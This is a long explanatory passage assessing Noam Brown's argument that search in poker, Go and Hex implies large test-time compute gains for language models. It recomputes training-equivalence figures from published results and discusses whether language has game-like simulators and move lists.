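# The argument from game-playing search to test-time compute in language models

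## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Test-time compute is the computation an AI system uses, after training, to answer a single question or choose a single move. The strongest programs for chess, Go and poker have long depended on it. They work through ways the game might continue before each move, and they play much worse when their developers turn that step off. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Until 2024, most of them started answering immediately, however hard the question was.

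Noam Brown, a computer scientist who co-created the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, argued in talks and interviews from early 2023 that language models would improve enormously if someone found a general way to let them compute for longer. He joined OpenAI that summer to look for one. In September 2024 the company released o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. Many people took its results as proof that longer computation helps language models as it had helped game-playing programs. But Brown and others have made the argument in more than one form, and o1's results support some forms much better than others.

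### How a Go program searches

The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its neural network takes in a board position and returns a policy and a value, terms defined in the *Alphazero Primer* for Lc0, an open-source chess program of the same design. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising. The value estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

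The program also needs a simulator, a procedure that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. In Go, the rules provide an exact simulator that takes almost no compute to run. The rules also determine who has won a finished game, so they serve as a verifier, the general term for anything that evaluates a finished result. A value function has the harder task of evaluating positions whose outcome is still undecided.

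The quickest way to play is to run the network once and make the move that the policy rates highest. AlphaGo Zero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for an earlier Go program. The "tree" has the current position at its root and possible moves as its branches. For every move *a* from every position *s* in the tree, the program keeps four numbers: N, how often the search has gone through that move; W, the sum of the values it found further down; Q, the average W/N; and P, the probability that the policy gave the move at the outset. It then runs a large number of simulations, each of which goes like this:

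1. Choose. Starting at the root, the program takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), uses the simulator to get the next position, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree, and the policy supplies P for each legal move there. N and W start at zero.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value *v* of the new position. Older versions of the method played the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves at this stage; AlphaGo Zero, as course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) point out, relies on the network alone.
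4. Back up. For every move on the path back to the root, the program adds 1 to N and adds *v* to W, with the sign reversed wherever it was the opponent's turn, and recalculates Q.

The term U comes from a rule called PUCT (predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move gets a large U if the policy gives it a high probability and the search has rarely visited it. As the search visits the move more often, U shrinks, and the choice depends more on the measured average Q and less on the policy's initial probability.

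Some invented numbers show the effect. Let *c* be 1.5, and let the policy give three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 16 visits, A has had 12 and averages 0.10, B has had 3 and averages 0.20, and C has had 1 and averages −0.30. The scores Q + U are then 0.38 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.00 for C, so the next simulation follows B, even though the policy gave A twice the probability. If the new position below B is valued at −0.6 for the player choosing the move, B's average drops to zero and its score to 0.37. A's score is now 0.39, so the search returns to A.

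When time runs out, the program uses the visit counts to choose which move to play, normally the most visited one. More simulations give it more chances to find that the move the policy rated highest was a mistake, so additional computation improves play without any change to the network.

Poker needs a different procedure because the players cannot see each other's cards. Brown's poker programs computed a better strategy for the hand in progress. The 2017 version had to look ahead to the end of the game, while a 2019 version had to look only a few moves ahead. So the programs for the two games the argument relies on most used different algorithms, but both spent time on the current decision.

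### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. In games, search during play brought gains that developers could otherwise have had only by enormous increases in model size and training (about 100,000-fold in both poker and Go, on Brown's estimate).
2. Language models cost a great deal to train and almost nothing to query.
3. Somebody can find a general way to turn more test-time compute into better answers, one that works outside a single game or domain.
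4. Therefore large gains in language models are available.

Brown came to the claim about games after his team's poker program lost to four professionals in 2015. The program had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but he told the podcast No Priors that it acted instantly during play, while the humans took time to think in difficult spots. He tried giving the program time to think as well, and it improved so much that he concluded his earlier work on larger models had mattered little by comparison.

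In his Stanford CS25 guest lecture, *Strategic Games*, Brown attributes poker researchers' slowness to recognize the value of thinking during play mostly to habits and incentives. The field had grown out of game theory rather than computer chess, and the annual competition between poker programs limited the resources they could use during play. Test-time compute also makes experiments slow and expensive, and people guessed that search might bring only a tenfold improvement. If a whole field could overlook a large gain for reasons like these, the fact that language models in 2023 answered immediately was weak evidence that they wouldn't benefit from thinking first.

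The claim about cost was plainly true of a single question. Brown told No Priors that the models of the day had probably cost around $50 million to train and that a query cost about a penny. He thought developers might manage two more tenfold increases in training before the cost became unrealistic, while hardly anyone was scaling up the computation used to answer a query. The comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because a company pays for training once but for queries every time. At a penny each, five billion queries cost as much as the training run. Brown's case is therefore strongest for the rare question on which somebody would spend a thousand or a million times the usual amount. His examples were new life-saving drugs and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was unsolved at the time.

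Brown had the least support for the remaining claim, that a general method exists. He acknowledged to the Stanford audience that nobody really had a general way of doing search, and that every success so far had been fairly specific to its domain. His argument was an induction from the history of the field. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds that general methods that exploit computation win in the end and that two of them, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. Learning had become general with language models but search had not, and Brown saw general search as the next goal.

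Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires a further assumption. Go and poker have exact rules, a known list of legal moves and an undisputed result. Extending the argument to language means assuming either that the large gains in these games did not depend on those features, or that language has workable substitutes for them.

### A conditional version and a stronger one

Brown gave the most careful version of the argument in February 2023, while he was still at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. In Imbue's podcast episode *Noam Brown, FAIR*, he said that how to use more computation at inference time (when the model is answering) was an open question, but "if you can do that, you can get huge, huge gains." He added that the methods used in poker and Go had always been relatively domain-specific, and that a truly general method would unlock a lot of potential.

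This claim is conditional. It doesn't include an estimate of the gain for language models, and one can accept it without believing that the method is near or even possible. Part of it is also nearly true by definition, since any general way of turning computation into better performance would improve performance. The substantive part is that the improvement would be "huge". Results from games support this by showing that performance can rise very steeply with the time spent on a decision, in at least a few hard domains where experts had not expected it.

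The stronger version uses the size of the gains in games to forecast the gains in language models. If search helped a poker program as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training, then reasoning should help a language model by roughly as much. This forecast can be wrong even if the conditional holds. Suppose reasoning turned out to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in training. A tenfold saving on a $50 million model is a lot of money, so the conditional would mostly hold, but the forecast would be too high by a factor of ten thousand.

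Brown has rarely, if ever, stated the stronger version, but he has often put its two halves next to each other. In the Stanford lecture, he went through the 100,000-fold figures for poker and Go, turned to large language models, and said that "you see something similar". He then only asked whether one could do substantially better by using more compute at inference. A listener could easily come away thinking that the 100,000-fold figure applied to language models.

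### What counts as search

Someone in the same audience asked Brown whether a language model that had learned to search internally would count, or whether he meant hand-engineered algorithms. Brown did not want to get into the details. He had just defined search as "the ability to scale the amount of computation to get better performance." Monte Carlo tree search is one example, and he suggested that another is something like chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

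Search, narrowly defined, means trying out continuations with a simulator and judging them with a value function, as in the four steps above. By that definition, o1 does little to confirm the argument. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, so a sceptic could say that the methods from games failed to transfer and something else worked. By Brown's definition, however, o1 is a clear case of search. He gave that definition before he joined OpenAI, so he did not stretch the word afterwards to fit o1.

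However, the evidence for enormous gains comes from search in the narrow sense, in domains with perfect simulators. It doesn't show that other procedures will produce similar gains because they are also called search. The broad definition also makes weak confirmation very easy to get. For example, asking a language model the same question forty times and returning the most common answer raises accuracy on many mathematics problems. This is a case of more computation improving performance, but it is almost no evidence about whether Go was a good guide to language.

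Brown set a higher standard than this, wanting a method more general than Monte Carlo tree search and better than the chain of thought that prompting could then produce. A fair test of the conditional version would be whether some method works across many kinds of problem and keeps improving over a wide range of computation. Testing the stronger version also requires measuring how much larger a model that answers at once would have to be, or how much longer it would have to be trained, to match one that computes for longer before answering. Several years of failed attempts, or methods that stopped helping after a few doublings of computation, would have been evidence against both versions.

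### From a dinner in 2021 to the lecture hall in 2026

Brown says he held the core of the view before he stated it publicly. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2025, he described a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Brown told Sutskever that human-level general AI was far off because language models lacked a general way to reason, and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be so hard to find. Brown now says he was wrong about the timing. He was recalling the conversation more than three years later, but his account is unflattering to himself and consistent with his cautious statements in 2023.

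In July 2023 Brown announced on Twitter that he had joined OpenAI to generalize the methods used in games. He reviewed the evidence from Go and poker, repeated that a general version could bring huge benefits, and wrote that success might one day mean language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. This is the closest he came to a numerical forecast, but it would be hard to judge whether it came true, because "better" has no unit and he hedged with "if" and "may".

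OpenAI had the evidence within months. Brown told Latent Space that around October or November 2023 he became convinced that the company had found the method it was looking for. He did not mention this in the abstract of his May 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, where he promised only to "point to potential future applications" of the research on games.

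In *AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson* (listed under 2024 in the *'AI chess' directory*, an online bibliography), Aidan McLaughlin argues from the history of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program he helped to research. Leela learned by playing against itself, and in 2019 it took the title from Stockfish, whose programmers had written its chess knowledge by hand. Leela's team then raced to train larger networks, but Stockfish regained the title, which McLaughlin attributes to its better search. He concludes that giving language models search, by which he means the ability to think for longer, might upend the scaling laws (the regularities by which models improve with size and data). He thinks it might also bring forward research that others expected to wait for the supercomputers of 2030.

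The chess history is more complicated than the lesson he draws from it. Leela also searches, so the two programs combined search and learning in different proportions. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, so its dominance since then is partly due to a learned value function as well as to search. The episode is good evidence that a larger network can lose to a smaller evaluator with better search, but it does not measure how much search would help a language model.

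When o1 came out in September 2024, its developers presented it as an answer to the question about generality. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded after the launch, Brown contrasted it with AlphaGo, which took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top humans without that time. AlphaGo's tree search was of no use in poker, but he said o1's way of thinking for longer works in many domains. The team had discussed at length how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. When they let it think for longer, at least as a baseline, it began to do this without anyone having designed it to. Asked about the limits, Brown accepted that returns diminish as thinking time grows.

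He also narrowed the claim in that interview, saying that extra time helps on problems where a correct solution is hard to produce but much easier to recognise, such as a Sudoku puzzle. It doesn't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they have never learned it. This limit isn't apparent in poker and Go, because every decision in them rewards calculation, but people ask language models both kinds of question.

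A month later, on October 22, 2024, Brown made the argument to a general audience at the TED AI conference in San Francisco. According to VentureBeat, he said that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand of poker had done as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, and that scaling thinking time was still "largely untapped" for language models. VentureBeat's reporter used the poker result to illustrate how businesses could get better outcomes with fewer resources. The headline gave the comparison as "100,000x more data", but Brown had been talking about model size and training time.

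The hosts of Latent Space also carried the claim over from games to language models. In the interview, Brown said that thinking before acting had been worth a model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger in the games he had worked on, and that in language models "you weren't really seeing that" at the time. In their written introduction to the episode, in a passage about reasoning models, the hosts wrote that test-time compute is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more model size and called this well understood. So the stronger version of the argument does have adherents, though they seem to be mostly people who summarise Brown.

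Brown also said in that interview that a model has to be fairly capable before extra thinking helps it. Reasoning on top of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have brought almost nothing, he said, just as a pigeon would not improve at chess by thinking for a thousand years. If he is right, the same hour of computation may not help one language model but help its successor a great deal. That makes it even less plausible that a multiplier from one poker program gives a single exchange rate between thinking and training for all language models.

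Brown's most recent version of the argument is a 2026 lecture at Stanford. Its slides, *RL for LLMs*, follow the order of the talk he gave while at Meta: the poker competitions, the effect of planning in poker, AlphaGo Zero with and without search, and then the question "Is there a general way to scale inference compute in LLMs?" The earlier talk offered no evidence beyond that question, but the lecture continues with prompted chain of thought, majority voting over many answers, and o1. He notes that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while current systems built around such models run for days or weeks.

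## How large were the gains in poker, Go and Hex, and how were they measured?

Brown's 100,000-fold figures for poker and Go are estimates based on measured gains from search. Researchers measured how much better a program played when it searched, and Brown then estimated how many times larger a program without search would have to be to play equally well. Nobody has tested the estimates by building a poker or Go program 100,000 times larger than an existing one. This factor, the training equivalent of the search, depends as much on how much programs without search improve as they grow as on how much search helps. If growth brings little improvement, even a modest gain from search converts into a very large factor.

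### Three small poker games

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) tested search in simplified versions of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to work out how close a strategy comes to perfect play. The simplified games stop after two or three of the four betting rounds and allow only a few bet sizes, which makes them small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its worst possible opponent than perfect play would.

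Poker gains are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets, and the other is half its size. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 of these units on average, because the players take turns posting the two bets.

A program without search prepares its whole strategy in advance. To keep the calculation manageable, it sorts card situations into buckets and treats everything in a bucket identically. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush might share a bucket, for example. For each sequence of bets, there are 1,286,792 distinct card situations in the two-round game, flop hold'em, and 55,190,538 in the three-round game, turn hold'em. Brown and Sandholm sorted these into as few as 200 buckets and as many as 30,000. The program looks up its moves in the resulting strategy, which they call a blueprint. In a talk at Stanford, Brown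 said the number of buckets is something like the number of parameters in a model.

A program with search uses the blueprint only until all the shared cards have been dealt. Then it computes a new strategy for the rest of that hand, distinguishing between card combinations that the blueprint treated as the same.

### From a sevenfold gain to a factor of 100,000

In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Brown described a graph comparing exploitability with and without search. Without search, using 100 times more buckets cut exploitability by about half. Adding search cut it about sevenfold. Extrapolating from the results without search, he said the model would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match the exploitability reached with search.

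The halving holds for turn hold'em, where exploitability without search falls from 684.6 with 200 buckets to 345.5 with 20,000. It doesn't hold for the flop games, where the same hundredfold increase in buckets cuts exploitability by a factor of about six to eight. Sevenfold is a fair round figure for the gain from search across all the games. Brown and Sandholm's strongest general variant cuts exploitability by a factor of 4.4 to 9.3, depending on the game and the number of buckets. In turn hold'em with 200 buckets, it lowers exploitability to 113.3, a sixfold cut.

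The paper gives no training equivalents, but Brown's figure of "about 100,000" can be checked by calculating one from its tables. If every hundredfold increase in buckets continues to divide exploitability by 684.6/345.5, or 1.98, then getting from 684.6 to 113.3 takes log 6.04 / log 1.98 = 2.63 such increases. That means 100^2.63, or about 180,000, times as many buckets. Brown's rounder inputs, a halving and a factor of seven, would give about 400,000, so his estimate is conservative by his own method.

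The same calculation for other starting points gives very different answers:

| Game | Buckets | Exploitability without search | With search | Growth in buckets needed to match search | Growth that would give every situation its own bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 | 180,000-fold, extrapolated | 276,000-fold |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.24 | 110,000-fold, extrapolated | 27,600-fold |
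| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.68 | 44,000-fold, extrapolated | 2,760-fold |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.13 | 110-fold, within the data | 6,430-fold |
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.69 | 9.56 | 140-fold, within the data | 6,430-fold |

Two of these results are impossible. Starting from 20,000 buckets, a 44,000-fold increase means about 870 million buckets, but turn hold'em has only 55 million situations. A blueprint with one bucket per situation would solve the whole game and leave search nothing to improve. The straight line still predicts an exploitability of about 107 at 55 million buckets, where the true value would be close to zero. The real curve must therefore bend sharply downwards somewhere beyond the measured range, which makes the true equivalent smaller than the extrapolated one.

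In the flop games, the exploitability curve steepens as the number of buckets grows. In large flop hold'em, going from 200 to 2,000 buckets divides exploitability by 1.7, while further increases up to 30,000 buckets divide it by about 3.2 per tenfold increase. Turn hold'em has 43 times as many situations, so even 20,000 buckets divide it coarsely, and the experiments there covered only the flat part of the curve. Nobody has measured whether the turn curve steepens beyond 20,000 buckets, but if it did so as much as the flop curve does, the figure of 180,000 would fall to about 1,000.

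The flop games require no extrapolation. In small flop hold'em, the program with 200 buckets and search has an exploitability of 9.56, and without search it needs almost 30,000 buckets, just under 150 times as many, to do as well (9.13). That ratio is the best-supported training equivalent in the paper, and it is about a thousandth of the one Brown quotes. The 200-bucket turn program was also a very weak starting point, since its exploitability of 684.6 is not much better than that of folding every hand.

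### Guarantees, and a search that made play worse

The 113.3 also depends on which kind of search Brown and Sandholm used. A Go program can analyse the current position and ignore all others, but a poker program cannot, because the right way to play the rest of a hand depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier.

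Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with a coin game. Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and either sells the coin or plays on. Selling earns Player 1 an average of 50 cents after heads and loses an average of 50 cents after tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses the result, winning a dollar from Player 1 if right and paying a dollar if wrong. Suppose the blueprint has Player 1 playing on after three-quarters of the heads and half of the tails. The coin is then heads 60% of the time when Player 1 plays on, so always guessing heads seems to be Player 2's best reply. But Player 1 can respond by selling after every heads and playing on only after tails, which earns an average of 75 cents a game. Player 2's original blueprint, which guessed heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time and forfeited otherwise, would have lost an average of 50 cents a game at worst. The best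 strategy, guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest, loses nothing on average.

So Player 2 solved the remaining game exactly but ended up worse off, because Player 2 assumed that the opponent would keep to the expected strategy. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving. It often works well in practice, and in small flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it beat every alternative, reducing exploitability from 9.13 to 0.55. But in large flop hold'em with the same number of buckets, it raised exploitability from 41.41 to 396.8. It had greatly reduced exploitability in that game with 200 or 2,000 buckets, so tests on coarse blueprints would not have revealed the problem.

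Safe methods compute the new strategy as if the opponent, for each hand they might hold, could either play on or take a fixed payoff and leave. If the payoff equals what that hand could earn against the blueprint, the new strategy is provably no more exploitable than the blueprint. This guarantee limits how much search can improve play. In turn hold'em with 200 buckets, the best fully guaranteed method reduces exploitability only from 684.6 to 424.4. A program without search needs about 4,000 buckets to match that, so the training equivalent is about 20.

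The method that reaches 113.3 relaxes the guarantee. It sets the payoff to an estimate of what the hand would earn if both sides played well, so its exploitability can exceed the blueprint's if the estimates are bad. The estimates turned out to be good. In one test, Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified game 0.02% the size of the full one. An expert opponent could have beaten the resulting strategy for one of the players by 112 units a hand, but the estimated value of perfect play from the simplified game was 35 units, close to the true value of about 37. The simplified game therefore gave the search the accurate values it needed, even though it produced a poor strategy.

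One method's 1.6-fold cut is equivalent to 20 times as much training, while the other's sixfold cut is equivalent to 180,000 times as much. The curve without search is so flat that even a small change in the measured gain greatly changes the training equivalent.

### Libratus in the full game

Libratus, the program that beat four professionals in January 2017, played the full game, in which nobody can calculate exploitability. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm instead tested it against Baby Tartanian8, their own earlier program and the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition. Libratus lost by 8 units a hand (plus or minus 15) when it followed its blueprint alone. It won by 18 (plus or minus 21) once the developers had removed actions that the blueprint rarely chose, and by 63 (plus or minus 28) with search as used against the professionals. Search therefore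 added 71 units over the original blueprint and 45 over the trimmed one. These gains are large by the standards of the field, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24. However, the 45-unit gain has a margin of error of about 35, and Baby Tartanian8 is a single fixed opponent that does not look for weaknesses.

Libratus beat the professionals by 147 units a hand over 120,000 hands. Brown's previous program had lost to professionals by about 90 units a hand in 2015. Libratus also had a better blueprint, which it repaired overnight where the humans' bets had exposed gaps, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

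Libratus's blueprint was much finer than those in the small games. It used 2.5 million buckets for the 55 million situations of the third betting round, and 1.25 million for the 2.4 billion of the fourth. Giving every situation its own bucket would have multiplied the number of buckets by only 22 in the third round and about 1,900 in the fourth. "100,000 times larger" therefore cannot be true of Libratus if it refers to how finely the program distinguished its cards.

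For bets, the factor may be too low. The full game allows nearly 20,000 different bets at some decisions, and a blueprint covers only a few of them. Brown and Sandholm tested the effect of a missing bet size in flop hold'em by letting one player bet three-quarters of the pot, which the other player's blueprint did not include. The program's exploitability was 1,465 when it rounded the bet to a nearby size in its blueprint, and 119 when it computed a fresh reply. Libratus computed fresh replies from the third round onwards. Without search, it would have needed prepared replies to every sequence of bets, and no realistic amount of training could have produced them for a game with 10^161 decision points.

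### Go: a gap of 2,130 points

For Go, Silver and colleagues measured playing strength in Elo points. A player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 75% for a lead of 200. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero, running on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, was rated 5,185. Its network without search was rated 3,055, so search added 2,130 points. The network alone was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Fan was the 2015 version that beat the European champion, and it searched with 176 graphics processors.

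With a gap that wide, the formula predicts that the raw network would win about one game in 210,000. Nobody can measure such a gap by playing the two against each other, so it is estimated through a chain of programs of intermediate strength. The scale predicts results well where it can be checked. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89, although those games allowed more time per move. Silver and colleagues also anchored the ratings to AlphaGo's matches against human players. They write that the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high, because programs that learn by playing themselves appear stronger against similar programs.

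Brown converts the 2,130-point Elo gap into a scaling factor using the rule of thumb that doubling either model size and training or the amount of search adds 120 Elo points. By that rule, the gap equals 17.75 doublings, or a factor of about 220,000. Brown rounds the gap to 2,000 points, which gives a factor of about 100,000.

The AlphaGo Zero paper has no experiment that would establish Brown's rule. It compares one finished network with and without search, at one thinking time, and doesn't test a series of increasingly large networks without search. It does show that changing a network's design can improve play, as more training or search can. Switching to a residual architecture, which makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. By Brown's rule, those two changes together were worth about a thousandfold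 increase in training.

The raw network was also trained using search. During training, AlphaGo Zero searched before each move of its practice games, and the developers trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected. Brown notes that without search in training, the program would have made little progress. The 2,130 points therefore measure only what search adds during play, and exclude what the network had already learned from search.

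### Hex: measuring the exchange rate directly

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) has the data that the Go paper lacks. Jones chose Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are simple, the board can be any size, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave him a fixed point for his ratings. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other about 700 million times. The whole project took about 600 GPU-hours.

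At each training budget, Jones took the best snapshot and measured how its rating rose with the budget. Between random play at the start and perfect play at the end, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones describes a toy model, credited to Paul Christiano, that behaves in much the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws *n* numbers and the other draws 2*n*, each of the 3*n* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with twice the computation wins two-thirds of the time. On the Elo scale, winning two games for every loss is a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, the same as in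 Brown's rule for Go. Jones suggests that a program may in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computation, with the better strategy winning, but he says that on his evidence the resemblance could be a coincidence.

The match is also not perfect. The toy model gives 400 points for a tenfold increase, while Jones measured 500, or about 150 per doubling. The difference looks minor, but it matters a great deal over a gap as wide as the one in Go. If a tenfold increase in training is worth *s* points, a gain of *d* points has a training equivalent of 10^(d/s). For *d* = 2,130:

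- at 400 points per tenfold increase, the equivalent is about 210,000 (Brown's 120 points per doubling is the same rate, rounded);
- at 500 points, it is about 18,000.

Neither number is very reliable. Jones's 500 points come from programs that searched 64 positions before every move, so a network that plays without search may improve at a different rate. The full range from random to perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board is also only about 2,000 points, less than the gap that Brown converts. Applying the Hex slope to Go requires assuming that it holds for a much larger game and over a wider range of playing strength than exists in Hex.

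Following a suggestion from Jared Kaplan, Jones also measured the trade-off between training and search without using a slope. On the 9×9 board, he took networks at different stages of training and let each search from 1 to 512 positions per move. He then looked for the combinations of training and search that reached a given rating. Ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search, so ten times more search had the same effect as about seven times more training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites this result, together with Villalobos's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), for the estimate that a tenfold increase in inference is often equivalent to a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training.

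For any one network, the gains follow an S-shaped curve. A small search helps little, a larger one helps a lot, and then the improvement levels off. Beyond that point, stronger play also requires training the network further. If the exchange rate held over the full range Jones tested, searching 512 positions instead of 1 would be worth roughly 200 times more training. This is the most direct measurement in any of the three games of how much training a search is worth, and like the flop hold'em figure, it is in the hundreds.

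### How much computation the searches used

These factors leave out how much extra computation a program needed per move, which can be estimated for Go. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or 20,000 in five seconds. The tournament network had twice as many layers, so it probably ran around 10,000 in that time. The raw network evaluates one position per move, so search multiplied the computation by about 10,000. The Elo gain from search therefore averages about 160 points per doubling, somewhat more than Brown's 120. At Jones's exchange rate from Hex, a 10,000-fold increase in search would be worth about 2,500 times more training. The three ways of converting the Go result give factors of about 2,500, 18,000 and 220,000.

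The strength of the AlphaGo programs depended on their networks as well as on computation per move. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) compares the hardware of the successive versions. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, ran on 48 TPUs and had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs and was rated over 1,400 points higher, because its network gave the search better moves to try and better estimates of how those moves would turn out.

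Libratus used far more computation per decision. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the program took about 6 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour) to prepare its blueprint and another 3 million for search. Each game used 50 machines of a supercomputer, which did the "twenty seconds of thinking" that Brown describes. If all of that search went into the 120,000 hands of the match, each hand took 25 core-hours, or 90,000 core-seconds. Looking up a move in a blueprint takes a small fraction of a second, but even allowing a full second per hand for lookups, search multiplied the computation by 90,000. So in both games, the programs that achieved a training equivalent of about 100,000 used at least 10,000 times more computation on each decision.

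The case for search is still very strong, because multiplying the computation for one move by 10,000 adds far less computation than multiplying training by 10,000. Jones had expected search during play to take much less computation than training, and he was surprised at first that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position that might come up.

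His figures allow a rough comparison of the computation used by extra search and extra training. A network good enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, and his largest training runs used about 10^17. By his exchange rate, a network with a tenth of that training can make up the difference by searching 480 positions per move instead of 32. The extra search uses about 220 million operations per move and the extra training uses 9 × 10^16, so the program would have to play about 400 million moves before the search used more operations in total.

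Libratus's search would have matched the computation used for its blueprint much sooner, after 240,000 hands at 25 core-hours a hand. The match was half that long, so its search used 3 million core-hours. Adding those core-hours to the blueprint's computation would have increased it by half. If buckets grow in step with computation, the turn hold'em curve suggests that exploitability would have fallen by only about 6%. In the small games, search cut exploitability by a factor of four or more. This comparison needs no extrapolation to millions of buckets, and it supports Brown's conclusion that his field had been using its computation in the wrong place.

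Later poker programs needed much less computation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* described a search with limited lookahead that beat earlier top programs using orders of magnitude less computation than DeepStack, a rival program whose training had taken over a million core-hours. Pluribus, the six-player program that Brown's team built on this idea in 2019, cost less than $150 to train and played on 28 processor cores. Poker researchers had long had the hardware for search but lacked an algorithm that could use it. Brown told the Stanford CS25 audience that Pluribus could have been built twenty years earlier if anyone had known how.

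## Does language have anything like a game's simulator and list of legal moves?

The searches in poker, Go and Hex all relied on exact rules that determined the next position, the legal moves and the final result. Language models have some of these when they write text but mostly lack them when they act, so a sceptic's objection that language offers none of them is only partly right.

### Writing a proof and placing an order

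A language model that writes has a perfect simulator in the sense that a program can compute the next state exactly and almost instantly. Suppose the model is proving that the square root of 2 is irrational. It has written "Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms" and now adds "Then p² = 2q², so p is even." The next state is the two sentences together, and the program can delete the second sentence and try another.

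Language has no rule for determining what a text achieves. The rules of Go guarantee that every move in the tree is legal and determine the result of every finished game, though they don't determine who is ahead in the middle of one. In a proof written in ordinary English, a false step can be added as easily as a valid one, and the last line can read "as required" when nothing has been proved. Formal proof systems can catch these errors, but most writing has no comparable check.

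An agent (a language model that carries out tasks through software) can't always predict or undo the effects of its actions. When it clicks "Place order" on a shopping site, the next page depends on stock levels and payment systems that it can't see, and the order stands even if it was a mistake. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates actions that change only the page, such as scrolling, from destructive ones that change data on the server. A destructive action can invalidate every earlier state in the search tree, so the program discards the tree and starts a new one from the current state. A Go program returns to the root of its tree thousands of times per move without this risk.

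An agent working in a laboratory or dealing with people faces the same difficulty. A robot that adds the wrong reagent to a sample has used up the sample, and nobody could be certain beforehand what the mixture would do. An agent that emails a low offer to a supplier can't unsend it, and the reply depends on the supplier's other customers. Simulated people are so far a poor substitute for real ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned simulators for language agents, describes a test in which GPT-4o first played the user. When a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced it, the agents' success rate dropped sharply, because GPT-4o had been too cooperative.

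### 361 moves and unlimited sentences

A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from on each turn. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2026 that a game played to the end can last about 300 moves. That makes up to 361^300 sequences of moves, or about 10^767, before subtracting duplicates and moves onto filled points.

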